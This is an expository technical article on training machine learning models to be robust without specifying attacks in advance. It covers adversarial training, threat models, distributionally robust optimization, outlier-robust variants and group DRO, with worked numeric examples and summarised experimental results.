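# Training machine learning models to be robust without specifying the attacks in advance

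## What a model can be made robust to without a list of attacks

Robustness is a model's ability to keep predicting correctly when its inputs differ from its training data. Some differences are accidental, such as those caused by a dirty camera lens or a new hospital scanner. Others are deliberate, as in adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to cause an error. The standard defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered by a particular attack. It works best when the developer has guessed the attack correctly. Other methods aim to make the model robust to a broader class of changes without guessing the attack, such as any modest reweighting of the training data or any input within a set distance of the original.

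The developers of an image filter might expect attackers to shift each pixel's colour by an amount too small to notice, and train the filter against such shifts. An attacker could then lay large coloured shapes over the picture instead. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) reports nearly the same experiment on research classifiers that sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. One of the attacks, Kaleidoscope, overlays coloured polygons and adjusts their colours until the model misclassifies the image.

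| Model | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under small pixel changes | Correct under Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (a common image network), ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training on small pixel changes | 54.5% | 38.9% | 0.7% |
| DINOv2 (a large model, no adversarial training) | 86.1% | 15.3% | 46.2% |

Adversarial training lowered the ResNet's accuracy on ordinary images by about 22 points. It protected the model against the pixel attack but barely against the polygons. DINOv2's 46.2% shows that the polygons don't defeat every model, but DINOv2 differs from the ResNet in size, data and training method, so the result doesn't isolate a cause. Real evaders also seem to prefer visible changes. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected over 4,000 advertising images that had evaded at least one detector of explicit content,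 and found obvious blur, noise and texture in them. Of these images, 35.6% passed all four detectors they tried.

### Ordinary training, threat models and robust risk

The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). A model has adjustable weights $\theta$, and a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly it predicts the correct label $y$ for an input $x$. The developer would like a small risk, meaning a small expected loss over the distribution $P$ that produces the data. Nobody has $P$ itself, only $n$ examples from it, so ERM minimizes the average loss on those:

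$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

A model with a low average training loss can still have a very high loss on a few rare examples, or a high loss on inputs very close to the training examples. Once the model is in use, its inputs may also follow a different distribution $Q$, which is called distribution shift. The relevant risk is then $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(\theta,x,y)$ instead of the risk under $P$, and the average training loss need not be close to it.

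A developer defending against deliberate changes needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defence without one is often impossible to falsify. Threat models vary a lot by task. For example, someone who disguises malware has to keep the program working, but has no reason to keep the alteration small.

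The part of the threat model that matters most for training is the perturbation set $U(x)$, the set of altered versions of $x$ that an attacker may submit in its place. For small pixel changes it is

$$U(x) = \{\,x + \delta : |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } j\,\}.$$

Researchers call this an $L_\infty$ constraint, because it limits the largest single change. The adversarially trained ResNet above learned with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, so each colour value could move by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Its test allowed 4. Given a perturbation set, the robust risk is the expected loss when the worst member of the set replaces each input:

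$$R_U(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{z \in U(x)} L(\theta, z, y)\Big].$$

If the loss counts errors, the robust risk is the share of inputs for which at least one permitted alteration produces a mistake. The ResNet made mistakes on 61.1% of the test images under the pixel attack, so its robust risk is at least that high. It could be higher, because the attack may have missed alterations that would have worked.

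Kaleidoscope has its own perturbation set, which consists of the images produced by different polygon colours. A coloured polygon usually changes the pixels beneath it by far more than 8 steps, so most of these images fall outside the set that the training covered. The defence's stated threat model never included polygons, so the 0.7% does not count as a break of the defence under the convention that Carlini and colleagues recommend, but the filter's owner is still exposed to the attack.

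### Adversarial training, step by step

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training its usual form, in which the weights are chosen to minimize the robust risk. Each update to the weights requires first maximizing the loss over $U(x)$, so training alternates between the two steps.

1. Take a training example $x$ and pick a random starting point inside $U(x)$.
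2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every pixel value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the result has left $U(x)$, project it back to the nearest point inside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, and call the final image $x^{\text{adv}}$.
5. Compute the loss on $x^{\text{adv}}$ and adjust the weights to lower it.

Steps 2 and 3 are projected gradient ascent, which the literature abbreviates as PGD. With $\Pi$ for the projection and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the inner search and the outer update are

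$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{U(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}, y).$$

The inner search can get stuck on a local peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no outliers. This is good evidence that a gradient search comes close to the worst case any gradient search could find, though it does not rule out an isolated higher peak. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection.

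Even with a perfect search, the developer would still have to choose $U(x)$. The first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) raised the permitted pixel change during training from 4 to 16 steps on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. On a scale where 100 matches a model trained on the attack being tested, the score against pixel attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, while the average score against six attacks kept out of training fell from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who tested only on pixel attacks would not have seen that the model had become less robust, on average, to the other six.

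Adding attacks to the training list, the obvious remedy, may do little against attacks that are not on it. When Kang and colleagues trained against two kinds of pixel attack together, which took twice as much computation, the average on the other attacks rose only from 50.7 to 50.9. Their everyday example of the problem is an ad blocker, which is trained on existing advertisements and then has to detect new ones whose pixels advertisers have altered to defeat it.

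### From an attack to a set of distributions

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) puts the worst case somewhere else. The developer describes a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might meet, the ambiguity set, and minimizes the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

Suppose 90% of the photographs an app receives are taken by day and 10% at night. Model A has a loss of 0.1 by day and 1.0 at night, and model B has a loss of 0.25 on both. ERM picks A, which has an average loss of 0.19. If the ambiguity set lets the share of night photographs grow to 30%, A's worst average loss is 0.37, so DRO picks B. If the set allows only 15%, A's worst average loss is 0.235, so DRO picks A. The designer has to choose how much the share of night photographs can grow, but doesn't need to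 know why it would.

The earlier formulas are special cases of this one. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the distribution of the training examples, the formula reduces to ERM. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution that results from replacing inputs with members of their perturbation sets, the formula becomes the problem that adversarial training tries to solve.

The idea is much older than neural networks. Under the statistician Abraham Wald's maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, and Mądry and colleagues trace their formula to Wald. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) credits the distributional version, DRO, to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Robust optimization, which Allen Soyster proposed in 1973, uses no probabilities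 and guards equally against every value in a set. That can make it too cautious to be useful. DRO is a compromise that guards against the worst average outcome across a set of probability distributions.

An ambiguity set defined only by a mean and a variance includes some very implausible distributions. More recent sets therefore form a ball around the training data, with a radius that the developer chooses. Distributions in an $f$-divergence ball mostly reweight the existing examples, while those in a Wasserstein ball move them. The developer fixes either kind of set beforehand. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, compare this to a driver who goes slowly however thick the fog is, rather than measuring the fog and adjusting the lights.

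### Natural shift, fixed attackers and adaptive attackers

Papers use "robust" for three situations that call for different evidence. One is natural shift, where the data changes without anyone trying to cause an error, as when snow falls or a new clinic's patients are older. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that limits on pixel changes cannot capture such variation. It proposes training against a model of the variation, which gives protection only as far as that model can imitate the real variation. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many variants of ResNet-50 on natural changes of dataset. Only the variants trained on more data were consistently more accurate under the shift than both the standard network and what their scores on the original data would predict. Adversarial training did not reliably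 help.

A fixed attacker always uses the same procedure, though its attacks may depend on the model, as in projected gradient ascent, which computes a new gradient for each network. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) calls such an attacker stationary and gives a learning algorithm that limits the trained model's error on that attacker's future attempts. The guarantee no longer holds if the procedure changes.

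An adaptive attacker studies the defence and designs a new procedure to beat it. For example, some defences distort the gradients that standard attacks follow. Those attacks then fail, but the damaging inputs still exist, and an attacker who understands the defence can find them by querying the model or using a different loss. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider a test with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

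Results from one of these situations do not always hold in another. A model that fails once in a billion random trials has about a 99.9% chance of passing a million of them, but an attacker needs to find only one failure. A model that resists the worst perturbation in a set also resists random ones from that set, but real snow may not be in the set. When Kaufmann and colleagues applied their snow, polygons and other effects at random, models ranked much as they do on ordinary image corruption. When the attack tuned the same effects, the results looked more like those for pixel attacks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models for similar reasons.

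### What each family of methods takes as given

No method can make a model robust to every possible change. If the set $U(x)$ in the robust risk contains every possible image, an attacker can replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat while the correct answer remains "dog". Only a model that answers "dog" to every image is always right on this example. The best achievable model therefore gives the same answer to every image, and with 1,000 equally common categories it is right 0.1% of the time. Some changes have to be ruled out, and methods differ in what the developer must supply to do this.

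| Family of methods | What the developer must supply | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DRO by reweighting the data | A divergence (a measure of how far two distributions differ) and a radius | Larger shifts, and usually inputs unlike any in the training data |
| Protection of known groups | Group labels on training or validation data | Failures within a group, and groups that nobody labelled |
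| DRO by moving the data points | A distance between inputs and a radius | Changes that leave the meaning intact but are large in that distance |
| Certified smoothness | A bound on the model's sensitivity, meaning how fast its output can change as the input moves | Changes larger than the certificate allows |
| Augmentation and input cleaning | A stock of image alterations, or a model of what clean inputs look like | Changes unlike the alterations, or ones that survive the cleaning |
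| Training on stand-ins | A substitute perturbation, in the input or in the model's hidden layers | Real attacks that affect the model differently |
| Hidden-layer training against harmful outputs | A description or examples of the outputs to prevent | Harms outside the description |
| Learning from a queried attacker | An attack procedure that the learner can call repeatedly | Other attackers |
| Learning with abstention | Unlabelled test data | Inputs on which the model declines to answer, possibly most of them |

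Some of these assumptions are easy to overlook. A learner that queries an attack procedure needs no explicit perturbation set, but Montasser and colleagues point out that whoever programs a perfect version of the procedure has to specify the set inside it. Randomized smoothing, which certifies predictions by taking a vote over noisy copies of the input, needs noise that suits a particular kind of change. Perceptual adversarial training aims more broadly, at any alteration that a person would barely notice, but it still relies on a more elaborate distance between inputs, because it estimates what a person would notice from the hidden layers of an image classifier.

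The assumptions also differ in how far a developer can check them. Developers can inspect group labels, and they can often prove a sensitivity bound from the model's weights alone. To check whether a stand-in resembles future attacks, they have to run experiments, which can only use attacks that somebody has already thought of. The radius of an ambiguity set is even harder to check. If the only concern is a small training sample, theory offers guidance, and the radius can shrink towards zero as data accumulate. But when the data distribution may change after training, more data from the old distribution do not determine how large the radius should be, and the developer has to use judgement.

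## Reweighting training data against the worst nearby distribution

The simplest form of DRO keeps the training examples as they are and changes only how much each one counts. In ordinary training every example has a weight of 1. Another distribution over the same $n$ examples gives example $i$ a weight $r_i$, and the weights still average 1, so $r_i = 2$ makes an example twice as common as before. More generally, $r$ is the ratio of the new distribution $Q$ to the old distribution $P$, and $\mathbb{E}_Q[L] = \mathbb{E}_P[rL]$. Searching for the worst distribution therefore means searching for the worst weights:

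$$\min_\theta \; \max_{r} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i L_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(r_i) \le \rho, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n r_i = 1, \quad r_i \ge 0.$$

Here $L_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The average of $f(r_i)$ is an $f$-divergence, which measures how far the new distribution is from the training data. The weights that satisfy the constraints form a ball of radius $\rho$.

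### Chi-square, KL and CVaR

The chi-square divergence uses $f(r) = (r-1)^2$, so its radius limits the mean squared change of the weights. Some papers use half this square, which halves the radius too. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses $f(r) = r \log r$. Under chi-square, the worst-case weights increase linearly with the loss if the radius is small enough that none of them reach zero. Under KL, they are proportional to $e^{L_i/\gamma}$, where the radius determines $\gamma$, so a few examples with very large losses can receive most of the weight.

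Conditional value at risk (CVaR) caps every weight at $1/\alpha$ instead of limiting the average change. The worst-case weighting gives the maximum weight to the share $\alpha$ of cases with the highest losses and nothing to the rest, so CVaR is the mean loss over that share. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe it as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of that size. The measure comes from finance, but it also fits this framework because any risk measure that satisfies a standard list of axioms and a continuity condition equals a worst-case average over some set of distributions, as Kuhn and colleagues explain.

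Suppose model A has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2.1 on five examples, and model B has a loss of 0.6 on each.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (ERM) | 0.5 | 0.6 | A |
| CVaR over the worst 40% | 1.1 | 0.6 | B |
| Chi-square ball, radius 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.6 | B |

CVaR averages the worst two of A's five losses, 2.1 and 0.1, which gives 1.1. In the chi-square ball, the weights that maximize A's average loss are 2 on the large loss and 0.75 on each of the others. Their mean squared deviation from 1 is $(1 + 4 \times 0.0625)/5 = 0.25$, which equals the radius, and the weighted average loss is 0.9. A KL ball of radius 0.105 gives the same weights. Reweighting can't change B's average loss, because all its losses are equal.

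Very little caution is enough to change the choice to B, which is better at any chi-square radius above about 0.016 and, under CVaR, at any share below 80%.

### From worst weights to a training algorithm

The inner maximization has one unknown per training example, but duality reduces it to a search for a single number. Take CVaR and any threshold $\eta$. Since the weights average 1 and none exceeds $1/\alpha$,

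$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i L_i = \eta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i (L_i - \eta) \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i (L_i - \eta)_+,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The two sides are equal for the worst weights when $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest. CVaR is therefore the minimum of the right-hand side over $\eta$. For model A the best threshold is 0.1, and the formula gives $0.1 + 2.0/(0.4 \times 5) = 1.1$, as before.

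For chi-square, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality plays the role of the cap, and the worst-case loss becomes

$$\min_\eta \; \Big\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+\rho}\,\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (L_i - \eta)_+^2\Big)^{1/2} \Big\}.$$

Losses below the threshold count as zero, and squaring gives the largest ones the most weight. A developer can minimize over $\theta$ and $\eta$ together, and the problem stays convex if the original loss is convex in $\theta$.

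Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, analyse a version that looks at only a small batch of examples at a time:

1. Draw a random batch and compute the loss on each example.
2. Find the weights that make the batch's weighted loss as large as the ball allows. With CVaR over the worst 40% and a batch of ten, the four highest losses get a weight of 2.5 and the other six get 0.
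3. Hold those weights fixed and average the examples' gradients with them.
4. Move $\theta$ a small step against that gradient, and start again with a new batch.

The batches introduce a bias that ordinary training doesn't have. Suppose a fifth of cases have a loss of 2.1 and the rest have 0.1. The true CVaR over the worst 40% is 1.1, but the average over random batches of five is only 1.04, because about a third of the batches contain no large loss. Levy and colleagues prove that for CVaR this gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the batch size. In their experiments with linear models, the gap was negligible even for batches of ten, and their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than methods that use all the data at every step. The convergence proofs assume a convex loss, so they don't apply to neural networks.

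### A shrinking radius for sampling error and a fixed one for real shift

A small chi-square ball has a second interpretation. Write each weight as $1 + u_i$. The changes $u_i$ sum to zero, so only the differences between the losses and their mean matter, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$\max_r \frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i L_i = \bar{L} + \sqrt{\rho \, \mathrm{Var}(L)},$$

provided that the weights which achieve this are all non-negative. Model A's losses have a standard deviation of 0.8, so its worst case is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$. Minimizing the worst case is thus the same as minimizing the average plus a penalty on the spread of the losses. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, point out the practical advantage: penalizing the variance directly usually gives a non-convex problem, whereas the DRO version stays convex whenever the loss is.

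Duchi and Namkoong use this to deal with sampling error, the difference between a finite sample and the distribution behind it. They shrink the radius in proportion to $1/n$, which makes the penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(L)/n}$, about the size of the error in an average of $n$ losses. With high probability, the trained model's true expected loss is then at most its worst-case training loss plus a term of order $1/n$. They construct an example in which the method's excess loss falls at a rate of $(\log n)/n$, while ordinary training's falls at only $1/\sqrt{n}$. The method can also do slightly worse than ordinary training, as in classical estimation problems where the statistical model is correct.

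A radius that shrinks as the dataset grows gives almost no protection against real distribution shift, so protecting against it requires a fixed radius. In a chi-square ball of radius $\rho$, a group that makes up a share $p$ of the data can grow to at most $p + \sqrt{\rho\,p(1-p)}$. If the radius is $4/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, a group with a 10% share can grow to 16% with 100 examples but only to 10.6% with 10,000.

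For a fixed radius, the model's expected loss under any distribution inside the ball is, by definition, at most the worst-case loss. Duchi and Namkoong also bound the error from training on finite data. For bounded losses and a chi-square ball, the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable by an amount that falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $f$ grows more slowly, like $r^{1.5}$, the ball allows larger weights on rare cases and the rate drops to about $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the excess takes eight times as much data instead of four. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors, because the worst-case loss depends on rare events that a sample may barely contain.

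In an experiment with a fixed radius, they replaced up to 10% of 60,000 handwritten training digits with typed ones, without marking which were which. With 1% typed digits, DRO cut the error rate on typed nines from 10.7% to 5.8%, and on all typed digits from 6.0% to 5.2%. With 10% typed digits, the error rate on all typed digits fell from 2.1% to 0.6%. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped by at most 0.2 points.

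If the developer can name a plausible shift, the formula for $p$ gives a starting point for choosing a fixed radius. For the photo app whose share of night pictures might grow from 10% to 30%, the radius has to be at least 0.44. This can be too cautious, because the ball also contains every other reweighting of that size, including many that nobody expects. Two heuristics from Duchi and Namkoong use data instead. One sorts the training data by outcome into five equal groups, holds out a fifth of each, and picks the setting with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The other tunes the radius on a small extra dataset from a population that is harder than average. In a simulation, 100 examples from such a population were enough to choose settings that also worked well on a rarer and more distant group. Neither heuristic guarantees anything about shifts outside the chosen ball.

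### Why the worst-case error rate changes nothing

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, which is its average 0-1 loss, where a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves that under this loss, the worst-case error rate over an $f$-divergence ball ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error rate does, until the worst-case rate reaches 100%.

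Within a chi-square ball of radius 0.25, the worst distribution for a classifier gives all its mistakes the same higher weight and all its correct answers the same lower one. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of cases, the weight on its mistakes can rise from 1 to 2.5, which makes its worst-case error rate 25%. If it is wrong on 20%, the weight can rise only to 2, but its worst-case error rate is 40%.

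The order can't flip, because the second classifier has more mistakes whose weight can be raised. Raising that weight to 1.25 is enough to bring its error rate to 25% as well, and this uses only about 0.016 of the 0.25 allowed. The rest can only raise the error rate further. The same argument works for every $f$-divergence because $f$ is convex. With a radius of 9 or more, both classifiers reach 100% and the criterion can no longer distinguish them. The criterion doesn't depend on which cases a classifier gets wrong at any radius, though that is usually what a developer who worries about shift wants to know.

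Two further theorems cover the smooth substitutes for the error rate, such as cross-entropy, that are used in training. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, DRO has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier. For a limited model with a single output and finite data, any point where DRO training can settle is also a point where ordinary training can settle when it uses a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily.

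A steeper loss can still change which mistakes a limited model makes. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) trained networks to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and measured accuracy on 16 overlapping groups. CVaR training raised accuracy on the worst group from 53.9% to 66.4%, while average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%. Because the CVaR model has a higher ordinary error rate, the theorem of Hu and colleagues implies that its worst-case error rate is also higher in any $f$-divergence ball (or that both are 100%). DRO training can therefore be useful for classification, as it was for the worst group here, but the theorem shows that the worst-case error rate is the wrong way to measure that benefit.

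As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose restricting the shifts. The developer sorts the training data into groups, for instance by class or by source, and every example in a group must get the same weight. Suppose one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%. The classifier with the 10% error rate makes all its mistakes in the small group, while the one with the 20% error rate is wrong on 20% of each group. With the same radius of 0.25, the small group can grow to 25% of the data. The first classifier's worst-case error rate is then 25%, and the second's stays at 20%. The ranking has reversed because the worst case now depends on which group the mistakes are in.

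Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on eight datasets, letting the class proportions change. On Adult, a set of census records, ordinary training had an error rate of 15.3% on unshifted data and 30.4% under the worst permitted shift. Unrestricted DRO did no better, at 15.4% and 30.4%. Structured DRO had a higher error rate on unshifted data, 18.7%, but only 19.1% under the worst shift. It had the lowest error under shift on seven of the eight datasets and roughly tied with ordinary training on the eighth. The test used the same groups and radius as the training, so the results show that the method achieves its aim when the developer has described the shift correctly. Group DRO, a related method, minimizes the loss of the worst labelled group.

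### Hard examples and wrong labels

Suppose that model A's loss of 2.1 in the five-example comparison comes from a labelling error, and A's prediction was right. Ordinary training still picks A, but both DRO criteria pick B because of that error. The effect is worse during training, because doubling the weight on the mislabelled example pulls the model towards reproducing the wrong label.

Zhai and colleagues found this problem in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Test accuracy was lower with CVaR and chi-square training than with ordinary training, and it fluctuated between passes over the data. They then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, choosing those that an ordinary model fitted worst, and DRO became stable and accurate on the remaining data. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ordinary training became only slightly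 worse, but both DRO methods again became much worse. The flipped labels are the clearer evidence, because the trimming probably also removed some correct but difficult examples.

Their remedy, called DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), changes the batch algorithm to discard a small fraction of the batch with the highest losses before computing the worst weights. Discarding the worst 20% of the five examples leaves A with losses of 0.1 on all the rest, so A wins again. DORO combines an optimistic choice of which data are clean with a pessimistic choice of how the clean data might shift. The optimistic step has a long history in robust statistics. Kuhn and colleagues note that choosing the best distribution in an ambiguity set, instead of the worst, reproduces many of that field's estimators. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to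 a Bayesian version of DRO.

| Accuracy on the worst group | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The gain is clear on CelebA but under one point on COMPAS. On CivilComments, the confidence intervals for ordinary training and DORO overlap.

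DORO cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare but genuine case, because both produce high losses. If the loss of 2.1 had come from the only night photograph among the five, discarding it would have removed the kind of example DRO is meant to protect. In practice, the fraction discarded can be close to the size of the smallest group. In CelebA, the smallest group is about 0.8% of the data, and worst-group accuracy was best when DORO discarded 0.5% of each batch. The theoretical guarantee is also loose for small groups. If the smallest group is 10% of the data and 1% of the data is corrupt, the bound on that group's loss is at least about three times the assumed limit on the typical (root-mean-square) loss.

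Zhai and colleagues also used group labels on the validation data, which DRO is supposed to do without, to choose the final model and the best value of $\alpha$. They report that none of the label-free selection rules they tried was satisfactory. Setting $\alpha$ to the size of the smallest group, as the theory suggests, would not have worked well either, since DORO did best on CelebA with $\alpha$ at 25%, about thirty times the size of that group.

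In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) argue that $f$-divergence balls are a poor starting point for corrupted data, because they can amplify the outliers that the filter then has to remove. They treat corruption before training and shift after training as separate problems, using outlier-resistant methods to estimate the averages needed for training and a Wasserstein ball to model the shift. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data is corrupt, the error in the worst-case loss is of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and the algorithm provably runs efficiently. The result covers models that apply a convex loss of limited slope to a linear score, which includes logistic regression but excludes the neural networks on which Zhai and colleagues tested DORO.

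### Inputs that the training data do not contain

Reweighting cannot add examples that are missing from the training set. If the training set has no photographs of snow, then neither does any distribution in an $f$-divergence ball around it, whatever the radius. In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) note that reweighting alone therefore cannot defend against adversarial examples, which are new inputs by construction. They study balls that allow the data points to move as well as be reweighted. The digit experiment may show the same limit. When the training data contained no typed digits, DRO lowered the error on them only from 17.4% to 16.8%, and it raised the error on typed sixes from 35.6% to 38.4%.

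*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) uses a generative model, such as a diffusion model, to supply the missing inputs. Its ambiguity set contains the distributions that the model can produce while still reconstructing the training data well, so a limit on the reconstruction loss replaces the radius. Up to terms that don't depend on the model's weights, this loss bounds the KL divergence $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ from the training distribution $P$ to the generated distribution $Q$. Ordinary KL balls limit $D(Q \,\|\, P)$, which can be infinite even when $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is small. For example, if $P$ contains only clear-weather photographs and $Q$ mixes in 10% snow, $D(Q \,\|\, P)$ is infinite, but $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.105$.

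Training alternates between the generator and the predictor. It first adjusts the generator so that its samples raise the predictor's loss, with a penalty that grows whenever the reconstruction loss exceeds its limit. It then draws a new dataset from the generator and trains the predictor on it. Wen and Yang prove that the predictor approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement, as long as the generator's search gets close enough to the worst case.

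They trained a forecaster on electricity data from California for 2023 and 2024 and tested it on 14 datasets from other years or from Texas, Queensland and Britain. Their method's mean squared error, averaged over these datasets, was 0.0163, compared with 0.0450 for ordinary training, 0.0288 for a KL ball and 0.0230 for the best competing method, which also uses a generative model. Part of the gain seems to come from the generated data, because fine-tuning an ordinary model on diffusion samples, with no worst-case search, gave an error of 0.0271, slightly better than the KL ball.

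The set still covers only what the generator can produce. Wen and Yang show that the shortfall in the worst-case estimate grows with the distance between the real future distribution and the nearest one the generator can represent. A developer has no direct way to measure that distance before the shift happens. The method is also harder to apply to classification, because a generated photograph needs a correct label, whereas a generated series in forecasting already contains the value to be predicted. A wrong label would create the kind of high-loss example that misleads DRO.

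## Protecting known and unknown groups

A developer who suspects where a model will fail can use a much narrower ambiguity set than a divergence ball. Like the structured method of Hu and colleagues, group DRO lets only the proportions of the groups change, but it sets no radius and permits any mixture of the groups, even one made up entirely of the smallest group.

### Training for the worst group

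In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) choose groups that expose a suspected shortcut. To build their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. A network can then do well on average by using only the background. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. The developer has to label the groups for training, but the finished model takes only the image as input.

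If $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$ and the weights $q_g$ sum to 1, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[L(\theta,x,y)] \;=\; \min_\theta \max_g\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}[L(\theta,x,y)].$$

The two sides are equal because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. An earlier algorithm jumped to the worst group at every step, which made training unstable in some settings. Sagawa and colleagues shift the weights gradually:

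1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta_q L}$, where $L$ is the example's loss and $\eta_q$ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum.
4. Multiply the gradient of the example's loss by the group's new weight, and move $\theta$ a small step against it.

Suppose the photo app has three groups, day, dusk and night, each with a weight of 1/3, and $\eta_q = 0.5$. The algorithm draws a night photograph with a loss of 1.4. It multiplies the night weight by $e^{0.7} \approx 2.01$, which raises it to 0.671, and then divides all three weights by their sum, 1.338. The new weights are 0.249 each for day and dusk and 0.502 for night. A day photograph with a loss of 0.2 would have raised the day weight only to 0.356. The extra computation changes the training time by less than 5%.

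### Why fitting every example defeats the weights

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training on Waterbirds and two larger datasets. On CelebA, the task was again to recognize blond hair, this time with four groups based on hair colour and gender. On MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

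The experiments also varied the regularization measures, which stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. One was a strong penalty on large model weights, 1,000 times the usual penalty for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds. Another was early stopping, which ends training after a few passes over the data.

| Test accuracy | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
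|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual regularization | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA, usual regularization | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI, usual regularization | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
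| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

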